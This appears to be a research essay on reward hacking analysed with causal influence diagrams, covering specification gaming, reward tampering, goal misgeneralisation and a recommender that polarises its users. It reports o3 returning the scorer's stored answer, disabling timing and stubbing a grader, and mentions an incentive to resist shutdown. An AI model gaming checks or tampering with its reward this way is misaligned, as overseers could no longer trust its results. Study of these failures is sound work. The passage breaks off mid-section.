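# Reward Hacking Analysed with Causal Models: Incentives, Mechanisms and Design Responses

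## Reward hacking and the causal diagram of an agent

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets high reward without doing the task its designers intended. It is mainly a problem in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for the results, and shifts towards the actions that produced higher rewards. The reward is a proxy for the task, so it can be high even when the task hasn't been done. A causal diagram of the system, its surroundings and the process that computes the reward shows the paths by which an action can raise the reward, and therefore which things the system could benefit from controlling.

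METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a clear case of reward hacking. METR, an organisation that tests AI models on software and research tasks, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. A scoring program timed the kernel and compared its output with a correct answer that the scorer had already computed. The code that o3 submitted searched back through the chain of running functions, found the scorer's answer and returned it. The code also disabled the synchronisation step that the timing depended on, so the kernel appeared to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time.

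o3 cheated even though it received no reward for its score on the test. METR takes this as evidence that o3 learned to cheat for reward in training and that the behaviour carried over to the test.

### Gaming, tampering and misgeneralisation

An agent can earn unintended reward even when the scoring works as programmed. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues reported training an agent on the in-game score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. This is an example of specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a flawed reward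 without altering the process that produces it.

Reward tampering is inappropriate influence on that process. In another of METR's tasks, o3 was asked to solve programming-contest problems, but it replaced the grading function with a stub that always reported success and submitted a trivial program. The kernel case seems to involve both kinds of hacking. Fetching the stored answer exploits a scorer that checks only outputs, while disabling the synchronisation corrupts a measurement the score depends on.

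A formal definition by Skalse and colleagues from 2022, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates, covers both. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and let $J_R(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under reward function $R$. A proxy reward $\hat{R}$ is hackable with respect to the true reward $R^*$ if there are two policies with

$$J_{\hat{R}}(\pi) > J_{\hat{R}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R^*}(\pi) < J_{R^*}(\pi').$$

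Circling the lagoon and finishing the race are such a pair. This definition depends only on the totals, so it covers replacing a grader with a stub as well as circling a lagoon. The two need quite different fixes, because a better scoring rule would have stopped the boat from circling but would not have kept the grader from being replaced.

Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which the system learns an unintended goal even though the feedback in training is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. In training, a bot that knew the order visited the spheres too, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that took the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed the bot and kept collecting penalties, even though it could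 observe them. Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralisation only if the system keeps the abilities that the intended goal requires. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary failure to generalise. The quickest way to tell goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking is to check the reward, which was terrible for the sphere agent and excellent for the boat.

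Authors define reward hacking and related terms differently. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply both "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" to unintended reward from any cause, and keep "reward tampering" for influence on the reward process. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "specification gaming" for the general failure and "reward hacking" to emphasise exploits of the reward signal or the evaluator. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) equates the two terms but also lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues instead distinguish flawed objectives from flawed environments. Their example of a flawed environment is a simulated game of hide-and-seek with a sound objective (stay hidden) but no boundaries, in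 which the hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards behind it forever.

The disagreement over tampering is more substantive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) classifies reward tampering as goal misgeneralisation: the designers wanted the system to learn their goals, but it learned that seizing the reward mechanism would bring more reward. In that argument, the system never had a chance to tamper during training and works out the possibility later, so it extrapolates wrongly from correct feedback. Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, model an agent that keeps learning in the same world that contains its reward process. When this agent tampers, it gets reward for doing so, and learning reinforces the tampering. Both descriptions can be right because they concern different kinds of system.

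The broad usage of "reward hacking" is more convenient for causal analysis. It covers every route to unintended reward, including two families of routes, gaming and tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of experiments, also classifies both as reward hacking.

### Observed and intended reward

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, which models a loop between an agent and the world. At time step $t$ the world is in a state $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$. The world then moves to a new state with probability $T(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$, which depends only on the current state and action. Each state yields a reward $R_t$, and the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. In the running example from the tampering paper of Everitt and colleagues, an agent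 pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

The standard model assumes that a designer can assign a reward to every state so that maximizing the total means doing the task. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and distinguish two rewards. The *intended reward* would express what the designer wants. The *observed reward* is the number the agent receives. A physical process produces it, using an implemented reward function (a program or a learned model), sensors that supply the function with data, and perhaps a channel through which the user can update the function. The intended reward is written $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, and the reward under the function running at time $t$ is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where the parameter $\Theta$ determines the reward function.

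Suppose an error in the program makes it count rocks as diamonds. An agent that fills the goal area with rocks is gaming the specification, because $\Theta_t$ was wrong from the start. If the program is correct but the agent finds a way to edit it, the agent is tampering, because its own action made $\Theta_t$ wrong. In both cases, observed reward goes up without any gain in intended reward.

### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

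Telling these cases apart requires a model of what affects what, such as a causal graph. In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that a change in the first can change the second, and the arrows never form a loop. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses a graph with three variables: the posts a recommender system shows a user ($D$), the user's opinion ($O$) and the user's clicks ($U$). Posts influence opinion, and both influence clicks, so the arrows are $D \to O$, $D \to U$ and $O \to U$.

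The graph gives only the structure. A *structural causal model* adds a function for each variable that computes the variable's value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and a background variable representing everything outside the model. All the randomness comes from the background variables.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, posts are either political or apolitical. Half of all users are excitable, and political posts make them heated. Otherwise, users stay calm. Calm users click on 2 out of 10 apolitical posts and 3 out of 10 political posts. Heated users click on 7 out of 10 political posts.

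An *intervention* sets a variable to a fixed value by replacing its function with a constant. This removes the arrows into the variable and leaves every other function unchanged. The intervention do($D$ = political) gives an average of 5 clicks, the mean of 7 and 3, while do($D$ = apolitical) gives 2. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Observing that a user is heated is evidence that the recommender showed a political post. But if a quarrel at dinner heats the user up, this has no effect on which post the recommender showed, because effects travel only forwards along the arrows.

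A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened to the same user, with the same background, if some variable had been different. Counterfactuals can also be nested. For example, the recommender could show political posts while the user has the opinion he would have held after apolitical ones. Every user is then calm, and the average is 3 clicks. In the notation of *Agent Incentives*, this is $U_{O_d}$, the clicks that result when a hypothetical post $d$ affects them only through opinion. This number lets us separate the effect of the changed opinion from that of the post itself. Political posts bring 3 more clicks than apolitical ones, 2 because of the changed opinion and 1 because of the post itself.

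### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph with an agent in it. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond nodes are utilities, whose expected sum the agent maximises, and round nodes (chance nodes) are all other variables. Solid arrows run into round and diamond nodes and show causal influence. Dotted arrows, called information links, run into square nodes and show what the agent knows when it decides. Its policy can depend only on this information.

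*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so the diagram has no dotted arrow from activity to the decision. Activity influences the step count on a fitness tracker, and a dotted arrow runs from the step count to the decision.

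In the recommender example, $D$ becomes a square and $U$ a diamond. Adding functions and background probabilities to the diagram gives a *structural causal influence model*, which has a function for every variable except the decision. A policy supplies the missing function by mapping what the agent observes, with a random element if needed, to a choice. With a policy in place, the model is an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals have their usual meaning. With the numbers above, always showing political posts gets 5 clicks and never showing them gets 2. Always showing them is the optimal policy, and two thirds of its advantage comes from its effect on the user's opinion. *Agent Incentives* calls such a dependence an instrumental control incentive, an incentive to influence a variable because the decision affects utility through it. The imagined designers wanted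 the system to show posts that suit the user's interests, not to make the user more excitable.

A Markov decision process with two actions needs eight nodes:

| Node | Shape | Incoming arrows |
|---|---|---|
| $S_1$, first state | round | none |
| $A_1$, first action | square | dotted from $S_1$ |
| $S_2$, second state | round | solid from $S_1$ and $A_1$ |
| $A_2$, second action | square | dotted from $S_2$ |
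| $S_3$, third state | round | solid from $S_2$ and $A_2$ |
| $R_1$, $R_2$, $R_3$, rewards | diamond | solid from $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ respectively |

The first action affects the second reward through the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ and the third through $A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. It also affects $R_3$ through the second decision, since the agent sees $S_2$ before choosing $A_2$. Neither action can affect $R_1$.

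This version of the diagram suits an agent that knows the reward function. For an agent that does not, the diagram needs an extra round node, $\Theta$, for the unknown parameter, with solid arrows to all the rewards and no dotted arrow to any action. The agent can then learn about $\Theta$ only from earlier states and rewards, so these need dotted arrows to its later actions.

In either version, an action can raise reward only by changing the state that the reward function evaluates, because no arrow leads into the reward function itself. The diagram can therefore represent the boat in the lagoon but not the stub that replaced the grader. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) adds a separate node for the reward function's parameters at each time step, so that paths can run from actions through the reward function to later rewards. The other kind of tampering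 that Everitt and colleagues distinguish, which targets the information that the reward function receives, requires different extra nodes. The modeller chooses which nodes to include, and the analysis cannot identify a route that the modeller has left out.

### From decision aid to prediction

Howard and Matheson developed influence diagrams in the 1980s to model decision problems, and the diagrams were traditionally used to help people make better decisions. The arrows did not generally have a causal meaning. Judea Pearl's theory of causal models, with its interventions and counterfactuals, supplied one. Before 2019, several researchers had partly combined the two approaches. Heckerman and Shachter gave a causal reading to the part of a diagram downstream of the decisions, and in 2002 Dawid proposed a version with functions in place of probabilities. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues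 made every arrow causal and applied the diagrams to machine-learning systems. Two years later, *Agent Incentives* based the theory on structural causal influence models. It describes its use of the diagrams as an inversion, because they predict what a system will do after training on a given objective in a given environment, rather than advise a decision-maker. A later survey by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, points to several other research groups that had adopted the method.

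Predictions of this kind assume that the agent optimises the utility represented by the diamond. After training, however, a model's parameters are often fixed and it receives no reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* therefore calls the agent's utility "a kind of fiction", but defends using it on the ground that the system still acts as if it were optimising the reward it had in training. METR gives the same kind of explanation for o3's cheating on an unrewarded test.

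If the sphere-following agent's training reward belonged in the diamond, the agent should have abandoned the misleading bot soon after the penalties began, but it never did. Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis of tampering to the reward that training supplies, and leave aside whether the trained system has adopted another goal. If it has, a modeller must first find out which quantity belongs in the diamond.

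## How incentives are read from a diagram

Once a modeller has decided what goes in the diamond, they can answer some questions about the agent from the arrows alone, before specifying any probabilities. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, defines four concepts for this purpose. A variable has *value of information* if the agent would do better by observing it before deciding, and *value of control* if the agent would do better by setting it directly. There is a *response incentive* on a variable if the agent's decision must change when the variable changes. There is an *instrumental control incentive*, or control incentive for short, if the agent gains utility by influencing the variable through the decision it actually has.

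Each question has a graphical criterion, a test that uses only the arrows in the diagram. The arrows have to be causal because, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues report in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a modeller can infer some incentives only from a causal model. If restless people hold strong opinions and also click a lot, opinions and clicks will be correlated in the data. But changing people's opinions will get a recommender more clicks only if opinions cause clicks.

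### Value of information

The simplest case is a bet on a coin. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, describe a decision-maker who earns 1 for calling the flip correctly and 0 otherwise. Someone who sees the coin first can always earn 1, and someone who doesn't can expect 0.5. The value of information is the difference, 0.5. For any variable $X$ and decision $D$, it is

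$$V^*_{X \to D} - V^*_{X \not\to D},$$

where $V^*$ is the highest expected utility the agent can reach, first with an information link from $X$ to $D$ and then without one. $X$ must not lie downstream of the decision, because the agent can't observe a result of its choice before choosing.

Now suppose the payoff depends only on the call. Seeing the coin is then useless whatever the probabilities and payoffs are, so the graph alone rules out any value of information.

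In a larger graph, the test is whether $X$ carries information about a utility that the decision can affect, beyond what the agent already observes. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with the calorie recommender from the fitness-tracker example, which now receives an estimate of walking distance as well as the step count. A program computes the estimate, with some noise, from the step count alone. The step count is useful because it is evidence of physical activity. The distance estimate is useless because it adds no information about activity beyond the step count.

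A rule called *d-separation* makes this reasoning a mechanical check of every path between two variables, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. A path is closed if the arrows run straight through a known variable (activity → step count → distance estimate) or spread out from one. A path is also closed if two arrows meet head to head at a variable, unless that variable or something downstream of it is known. For example, a burglar and an earthquake can each set off an alarm. The two are independent, but once the alarm has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. If every path between two variables is closed, they are d-separated, and neither carries information about the other in any model with that graph.

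A graph admits value of information for $X$ exactly when $X$ is d-connected to at least one utility downstream of the decision $D$, given $D$ and the agent's other observations. "Admits" means that $X$ has value of information in at least one model with that graph.

The head-to-head rule matters because a variable can be useful only in combination with another. Suppose an agent must guess a random bit and sees only whether that bit matches a second random bit. The agent can do no better than chance. If it also sees the second bit, it can always work out the first, even though the two bits are independent. Carey and colleagues explain that the proof of the criterion uses chains of such bits.

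### Response incentives

An observation that fails this test is *nonrequisite*, and an optimal policy can ignore it. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. In the fitness example, this removes only the link from the distance estimate.

A variable $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to $X$ if, for some setting of the background variables, an intervention on $X$ would change the decision. A graph admits a response incentive on $X$ exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from $X$ to $D$. Physical activity meets this condition because such a path runs from it through the step count to $D$, although the system never observes activity itself.

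There is a response incentive on a variable only if every optimal policy responds to it, which matters when several policies are optimal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) describes a recommender whose user prefers either comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches this preference or is addictive. The recommender knows the preference. It can maximise watch time by matching the preference or by showing addictive content to everyone. Since the addictive policy does not depend on the preference, there is no response incentive on the preference in this model, even though the graph admits one.

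A variable can have value of information without a response incentive, or the reverse. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each. In the first, a lecturer is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Knowing which students are going to be ill would help, but the lecturer can't find out in time, so illness has value of information but no response incentive. In the second, a system estimates the risk of car accidents from people's addresses. Race affects address, and address affects the rate of recorded accidents. Race has no value of information because it adds nothing about the records once the address is known. It can still have a response incentive, since a different race could have led to a different address and so to a different estimate.

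Designers sometimes want a response incentive, for example when a human overseer gives an AI system a corrective instruction. Carey and colleagues note that some optimal policy does not respond to the instruction if no directed path leads from it to the decision through an observation with positive value of information.

### Value of control

Value of control concerns a power that the agent may not have. Imagine that it could choose how $X$ depends on its parents as well as choosing its policy. If $g$ is the replacement for the function of $X$, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the agent's utilities, then $X$ has positive value of control when

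$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\,g} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}_{g}].$$

A graph allows control over $X$ to be valuable exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility. Physical activity meets this condition because it affects fitness directly. The step count also meets it, but its only path to fitness runs through the decision. Controlling it is valuable because a more accurate count would lead to a better recommendation.

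In 2019, Everitt and colleagues called positive value of control an "intervention incentive". Carey and colleagues pointed out a year later that, under this definition, a chess program would always have an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if the program could do nothing to bring this about. They introduced the control incentive, which is restricted to what the agent's own decision can influence.

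### The instrumental control incentive

An agent following an optimal policy $\pi^*$ observes $\mathbf{pa}_D$, the values of the variables with information links into its decision, and makes its choice. Suppose that choice stays the same, but $X$ takes the value $X_d$ that it would have had if the agent had chosen some alternative $d$. The resulting utility is the nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$. All the effects of the decision that bypass $X$ stay the same, so any change in utility must come through $X$.

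There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some observation $\mathbf{pa}_D$ with positive probability and some alternative decision $d$ give

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D\,] \;\neq\; 0.$$

The graphical criterion is short. A graph with one decision admits a control incentive on $X$ exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility:

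$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to U.$$

Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob's decision affects both the payout and the car, but only the payout affects his utility, so he has a control incentive only on the payout. They use the example to explain their definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as happy with another action guaranteed to produce the same outcome. They prove that the graphical criterion for intention is the same as the one for control incentives.

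An incentive requires a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility. To prove this, suppose the graph has no such path. Then either $D$ has no directed path to $X$, or $X$ has none to any utility, since otherwise the two paths would join. In the first case, changing the decision leaves $X$ unchanged, so $X_d = X$ and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$. In the second, changing $X$ changes no utility, so again $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$. The expected difference is therefore zero for any functions and probabilities.

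To prove the converse, one model with the incentive is enough. Let every variable be 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all the others are 0. The utility at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ is instead given the value it would have had under the choice 0, the rest of the path copies that 0 and the utility falls to 0.

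The criterion is *sound* because a missing path rules out the incentive in every model with that graph. It is *complete* because a path guarantees that at least one model with the graph has the incentive, so no test based only on the arrows could rule out more cases. Everitt and colleagues prove both properties for all four criteria. A designer can therefore rely on a missing path if the graph is right, but should treat a path as a reason to check the numbers in the model.

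For the fitness tracker, the graph admits the following:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Step count | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Distance estimate | no | no | no | no |
| Fitness | not applicable (downstream of the decision) | no | yes | yes |

The system would benefit from a more active user, but its only decision is the calorie recommendation, which does not affect activity in this diagram. It can have a control incentive only on fitness.

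### A recommender that polarises its user

In the earlier recommender example, political posts would have attracted more clicks than apolitical ones even without changing the user's opinion. With other numbers, the effect on opinion can decide which post the system shows. Suppose a recommender chooses between an apolitical post, which leaves the user neutral, and a polarising post, which makes the user polarised. The invented click rates are:

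| Post | Neutral user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Polarising | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The recommender can reach only two of these four outcomes: the apolitical post with a neutral user, which earns 0.50, and the polarising post with a polarised user, which earns 0.70. The optimal policy is therefore to show the polarising post.

The test for a control incentive on opinion keeps the polarising post but gives the user the opinion that the apolitical post would have produced. This user is neutral, and the click rate is 0.40. Since this differs from the post's actual rate of 0.70, there is a control incentive on opinion, as the path $D \to O \to U$ allows. Without its effect on opinion, the polarising post's click rate would be 0.10 lower than the apolitical post's, so the system shows the polarising post only because it changes the user's opinion.

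The path has two arrows, and Carey and colleagues suggest removing the one from opinion to reward. They see little to be done about the arrow from posts to opinion. In their redesign, the system's reward is no longer the user's actual clicks but the clicks that a model of the *original* user predicts. If the user starts out neutral, the polarising post now earns 0.40 and the apolitical post earns 0.50, so the choice is reversed. The polarising post would still polarise the user, but the system no longer gains anything from this. (A path-specific objective is a more general remedy of the same kind, which counts only the effects that travel along chosen paths.)

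The redesign removes the incentive to change the user, but it doesn't stop the system from showing polarising posts. If the user is already polarised, the predictions are 0.45 for the apolitical post and 0.70 for the polarising one, so the system will show the polarising post.

The prediction must also exclude the posts' effect on opinion. If it is based on data from users who had already seen a series of polarising posts, the predicted clicks could still reflect that effect. Carey and colleagues suggest using a prediction model that treats posts as independent, or one trained on data from users who each saw a single post. They also warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. A system with an incentive on something correlated with opinion might make the same choices as one with an incentive on opinion itself.

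### Strength, direction and optimality

A diagram can't show how strong an incentive is. If the polarising post received 0.51 from a polarised user instead of 0.70, its advantage over the apolitical post would shrink from 0.20 to 0.01, but the diagram would be the same. If the user's opinion had no effect on clicks, the incentive would disappear, and the model would still fit the diagram, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible.

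The graph also does not show which way the agent would push. Suppose the polarising post polarises only one user in five. Its average click rate is then 0.46 ($0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.70$), so the recommender does better with the apolitical post, at 0.50. There is still a control incentive on opinion, but the recommender now gains by keeping the user neutral. If it showed the apolitical post but the user's opinion responded as if to the polarising one, the click rate would fall to 0.49 ($0.8 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.45$). A control incentive can be harmless or harmful. For example, the coffee-fetching robot described by Ward and colleagues has one on getting the beans and another on resisting shutdown.

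Value of control is a poor measure of how strong an incentive is, because it can rise when the recommender's posts become less effective at changing opinion. With the original click rates, the value of control over opinion is zero, since the recommender already gets the best entry in the table, 0.70. If the polarising post worked on only half of users, it would earn 0.55, and direct control over opinion would be worth another 0.15.

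All four definitions assume that the agent follows an optimal policy or could find one. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour that requires no knowledge of how the agent works but assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A recommender that never tried a polarising post during training might never discover that such posts get more clicks. A badly trained one might polarise users for no gain, even under the redesigned reward.

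### Several decisions

The criteria above apply to diagrams with one decision, but reinforcement learning agents usually act many times. One workaround is to treat the choice of a whole policy as the single decision, which Ward and colleagues consider sufficient for many problems, including Markov decision processes. But every variable that any action can affect is then downstream of the same node, so the diagram no longer shows which incentives apply to which action.

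*MONA* (2025) instead applies the control-incentive criterion to one action at a time. It proves that each action of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward in the episode. In the small two-action Markov decision process, the first action therefore has control incentives on $S_2$, $R_2$, $S_3$ and $R_3$, and the second only on $S_3$ and $R_3$. Under the paper's proposed training method, each action has control incentives only on its immediate results.

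Value of information is harder to extend to several decisions, because what one decision gains from an observation can depend on what later decisions do with it. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gave the first complete criterion for this case. A diagram is *soluble* if the agent can always choose the best rule for a later decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This holds, for example, when the agent remembers all its past decisions and observations. The criterion removes nonrequisite links one at a time, since removing one can make another nonrequisite. The order of removal does not affect the result. An observation of a chance variable can be valuable exactly when its link remains at the end.

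For each surviving link, the proof has to construct a model in which the observation has value. With one decision, the model can simply reward the agent for repeating what it saw. Two decisions are harder, because the reward may depend on the first only through the second, and the agent may be able to produce the right answer at the second whatever it did at the first. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this with a string of random bits. The first decision determines which position in the string the agent sees before the second. At the second decision, the agent must name a position and state the bit there, and it earns a point if the bit is right. It can be sure of the point only by naming the position it saw, which reveals what the first decision was. The model can therefore award another point if the first decision matches the original observation, and the agent can't be sure of earning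 that point without seeing the observation.

Van Merwijk and colleagues also apply the criterion to a system that receives suggested actions from a human. The suggestions can have positive value of information, which supports an earlier claim that such a system can learn about its reward from human orders. For diagrams with several decisions, they leave value of control, response incentives and control incentives to future work.

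Analysing an agent that forgets requires different tools. Suppose an agent makes two decisions. It sees a coin before the first, but before the second it sees only what its first decision was. It earns 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The agent can always earn 1 by copying the coin in its first decision, as a message to itself, and repeating that choice in its second. Without the message, it can expect only 0.5. Carey and colleagues found that none of the existing criteria settled even this small case. They proved that one condition of a broader criterion, due to Lee and Bareinboim, is necessary for ruling out value of information in a wide class of graphs for such agents. It is still unknown whether the whole criterion is complete.

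These results also bear on control, because an agent may influence something now in order to exploit it later. A recommender might polarise a user today so that tomorrow's posts get more clicks, and the path from today's post to those clicks may run through tomorrow's decision. According to Carey and colleagues, an agent can intentionally manipulate a variable to bring about an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision through that variable to the outcome, and every later decision on the path benefits from the observation that precedes it on the path. If tomorrow's recommender would do just as well without knowing the user's opinion, the path through tomorrow's decision creates no incentive to polarise the user. The user's opinion might still affect tomorrow's clicks directly, and that path would need a separate check.

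## What makes an incentive harmful

The test for a control incentive picks out both incentives a designer wants and incentives a designer should worry about. The recommender in *Agent Incentives* has a control incentive on the user's clicks and another on the user's opinions. Its designers want the incentive on clicks, because without it the system would have no incentive to choose good posts. They don't want the incentive on opinions, but the arrows in the causal diagram don't show that opinions are off limits.

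Distinguishing harmful incentives from harmless ones requires information from outside the causal diagram. Researchers have tried to distinguish them by the variable the agent influences, the route by which reward rises, the kind of influence, and the agent's reasons for acting.

### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the environment *delicate* if it is both *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A user's political opinions plausibly meet both conditions. Few designers could write down which opinions a user ought to have, and a system that shifts opinions to collect clicks could do harm because its reward doesn't depend on whether the shift is good.

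Farquhar and colleagues list five reasons why a variable might be subtle:

| Source of subtlety | The difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not ordered | No ethical ranking of the values exists, or it would be wrong to codify one | A user's political views |
| Vague | A ranking exists, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it | Preferences that designers can rank only roughly |
| Unenforceable | The agent can disable the penalty | The physical implementation of the reward function |
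| Illegal | The law might forbid the reward | The market price of an asset |
| Structural | The designers choose not to reward the variable, because of its role in a larger system | A performance measure that another agent relies on |

Leaving a subtle variable out of the reward function is not enough to prevent an incentive to influence it. The recommender's reward did not include opinions, but the incentive arose because opinions affect clicks.

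Removing the incentive makes the system safe only if the variable is also *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare a variable that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut when handled at random or even used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are subject to influences that pull in many directions.

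Stability can fail even in the redesigned recommender, whose reward is the original user's predicted clicks. Suppose neutral users click on 60% of polarising posts and 50% of apolitical ones. The system then shows the polarising post and the user becomes polarised, even though the system has no control incentive on opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues found a milder version of this in a simulation built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Training that removed the incentive to influence preferences slowed preference drift without much loss of accuracy. But it didn't stop the drift, some of which occurred even when recommendations were random. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift because it keeps showing people the same topics.

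Showing that a variable is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which a single example can do. No manipulable variable is stable under every possible behaviour, because deliberate manipulation is one of those behaviours. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat stability as an empirical question and a matter of degree.

The label "delicate" also rests on a moral choice. In the simulation, satisfied users became more likely to return, so the recommender could gain by influencing loyalty as well as preferences. Farquhar and colleagues treated only preferences as delicate because they assumed that a system may fairly build loyalty through good service. Someone worried about compulsive use of social media might have treated loyalty as delicate too.

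### When designers trust a reward

Another approach is to ask how the agent's reward increases. In their work on tampering, Everitt and colleagues start from the conditions under which a designer expects the implemented reward function to match the intended one, at least eventually. Typically, the agent must leave the function's code alone and not interfere with the feedback that trains it. The formal model represents these conditions as a set of permitted combinations of state and action. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions.

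These conditions matter because a legitimate correction and an act of tampering can follow the same causal path. In one version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function to reward diamonds. The agent can also step on tiles that directly change the function's parameters. Both actions change the later reward function through the arrow $A_1 \to \Theta_2$. Everitt and colleagues count only the second as tampering, because their conditions are that the agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles.

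Whether an incentive is harmful also depends on what the user values. The user in this world benefits from where the diamonds are, and rarely from the contents of the reward function. The designers would therefore like the agent to earn its reward by moving diamonds ($A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$), not by changing the reward function ($A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$). Some influence on sensors is also acceptable. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but within the range the designers intended.

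The recommender's designer might trust clicks as evidence that a post is useful only while the posts have little effect on the user's emotions and opinions. Polarising the user breaks this condition, even if nobody has changed any code. Everitt and colleagues apply this reasoning to the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional states to generate more likes. If the hypothesis is true and the intended task is to serve useful content, they count this influence as reward tampering by present-day systems. For a political campaign that aims to change opinions, however, the same influence might be the intended task.

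A reward can also be unreliable from the start. The boat in the lagoon did not tamper with the scoring process, but its incentive to keep hitting the same targets was still harmful to the task. Checking whether the conditions for trusting a reward have been broken will therefore find tampering but can miss specification gaming.

### Learning the goal and changing it

An agent that does not know exactly what its user wants can have a reason to influence the user's feedback, though not necessarily to distort it. Everitt and colleagues explain that if every directed path from a variable to reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent can gain from influencing that variable only by making it more informative.

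Suppose the recommender asks a user about their interests before it chooses any posts. In a simple diagram, the answers affect clicks only by helping the system choose, and the questions have no effect on the interests. The system gains from clear answers but not from changing the interests. A system that made the user's interests more predictable would also choose posts more easily, but it would have changed the interests it was supposed to serve.

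An incentive to learn is often what the designer wants, but the agent may act on it in harmful ways. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to find out more about their preferences. A recommender might block the feed until the user has completed a long questionnaire. It might also show an inflammatory post just to see which side the user takes. That post could polarise the user even if the system had no use for a polarised user. Designers therefore need to ask what the agent may do to get its information, as well as what it wants the information for. (Agents built to learn their goals in this way have a section of their own below.)

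### Intended effects and side effects

People often judge an act by whether the harm it causes is a means to an end or a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) illustrate this with the trolley problem in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people find pulling the lever reasonable. In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five, who survive only because hitting the man stops the trolley. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in this variant.

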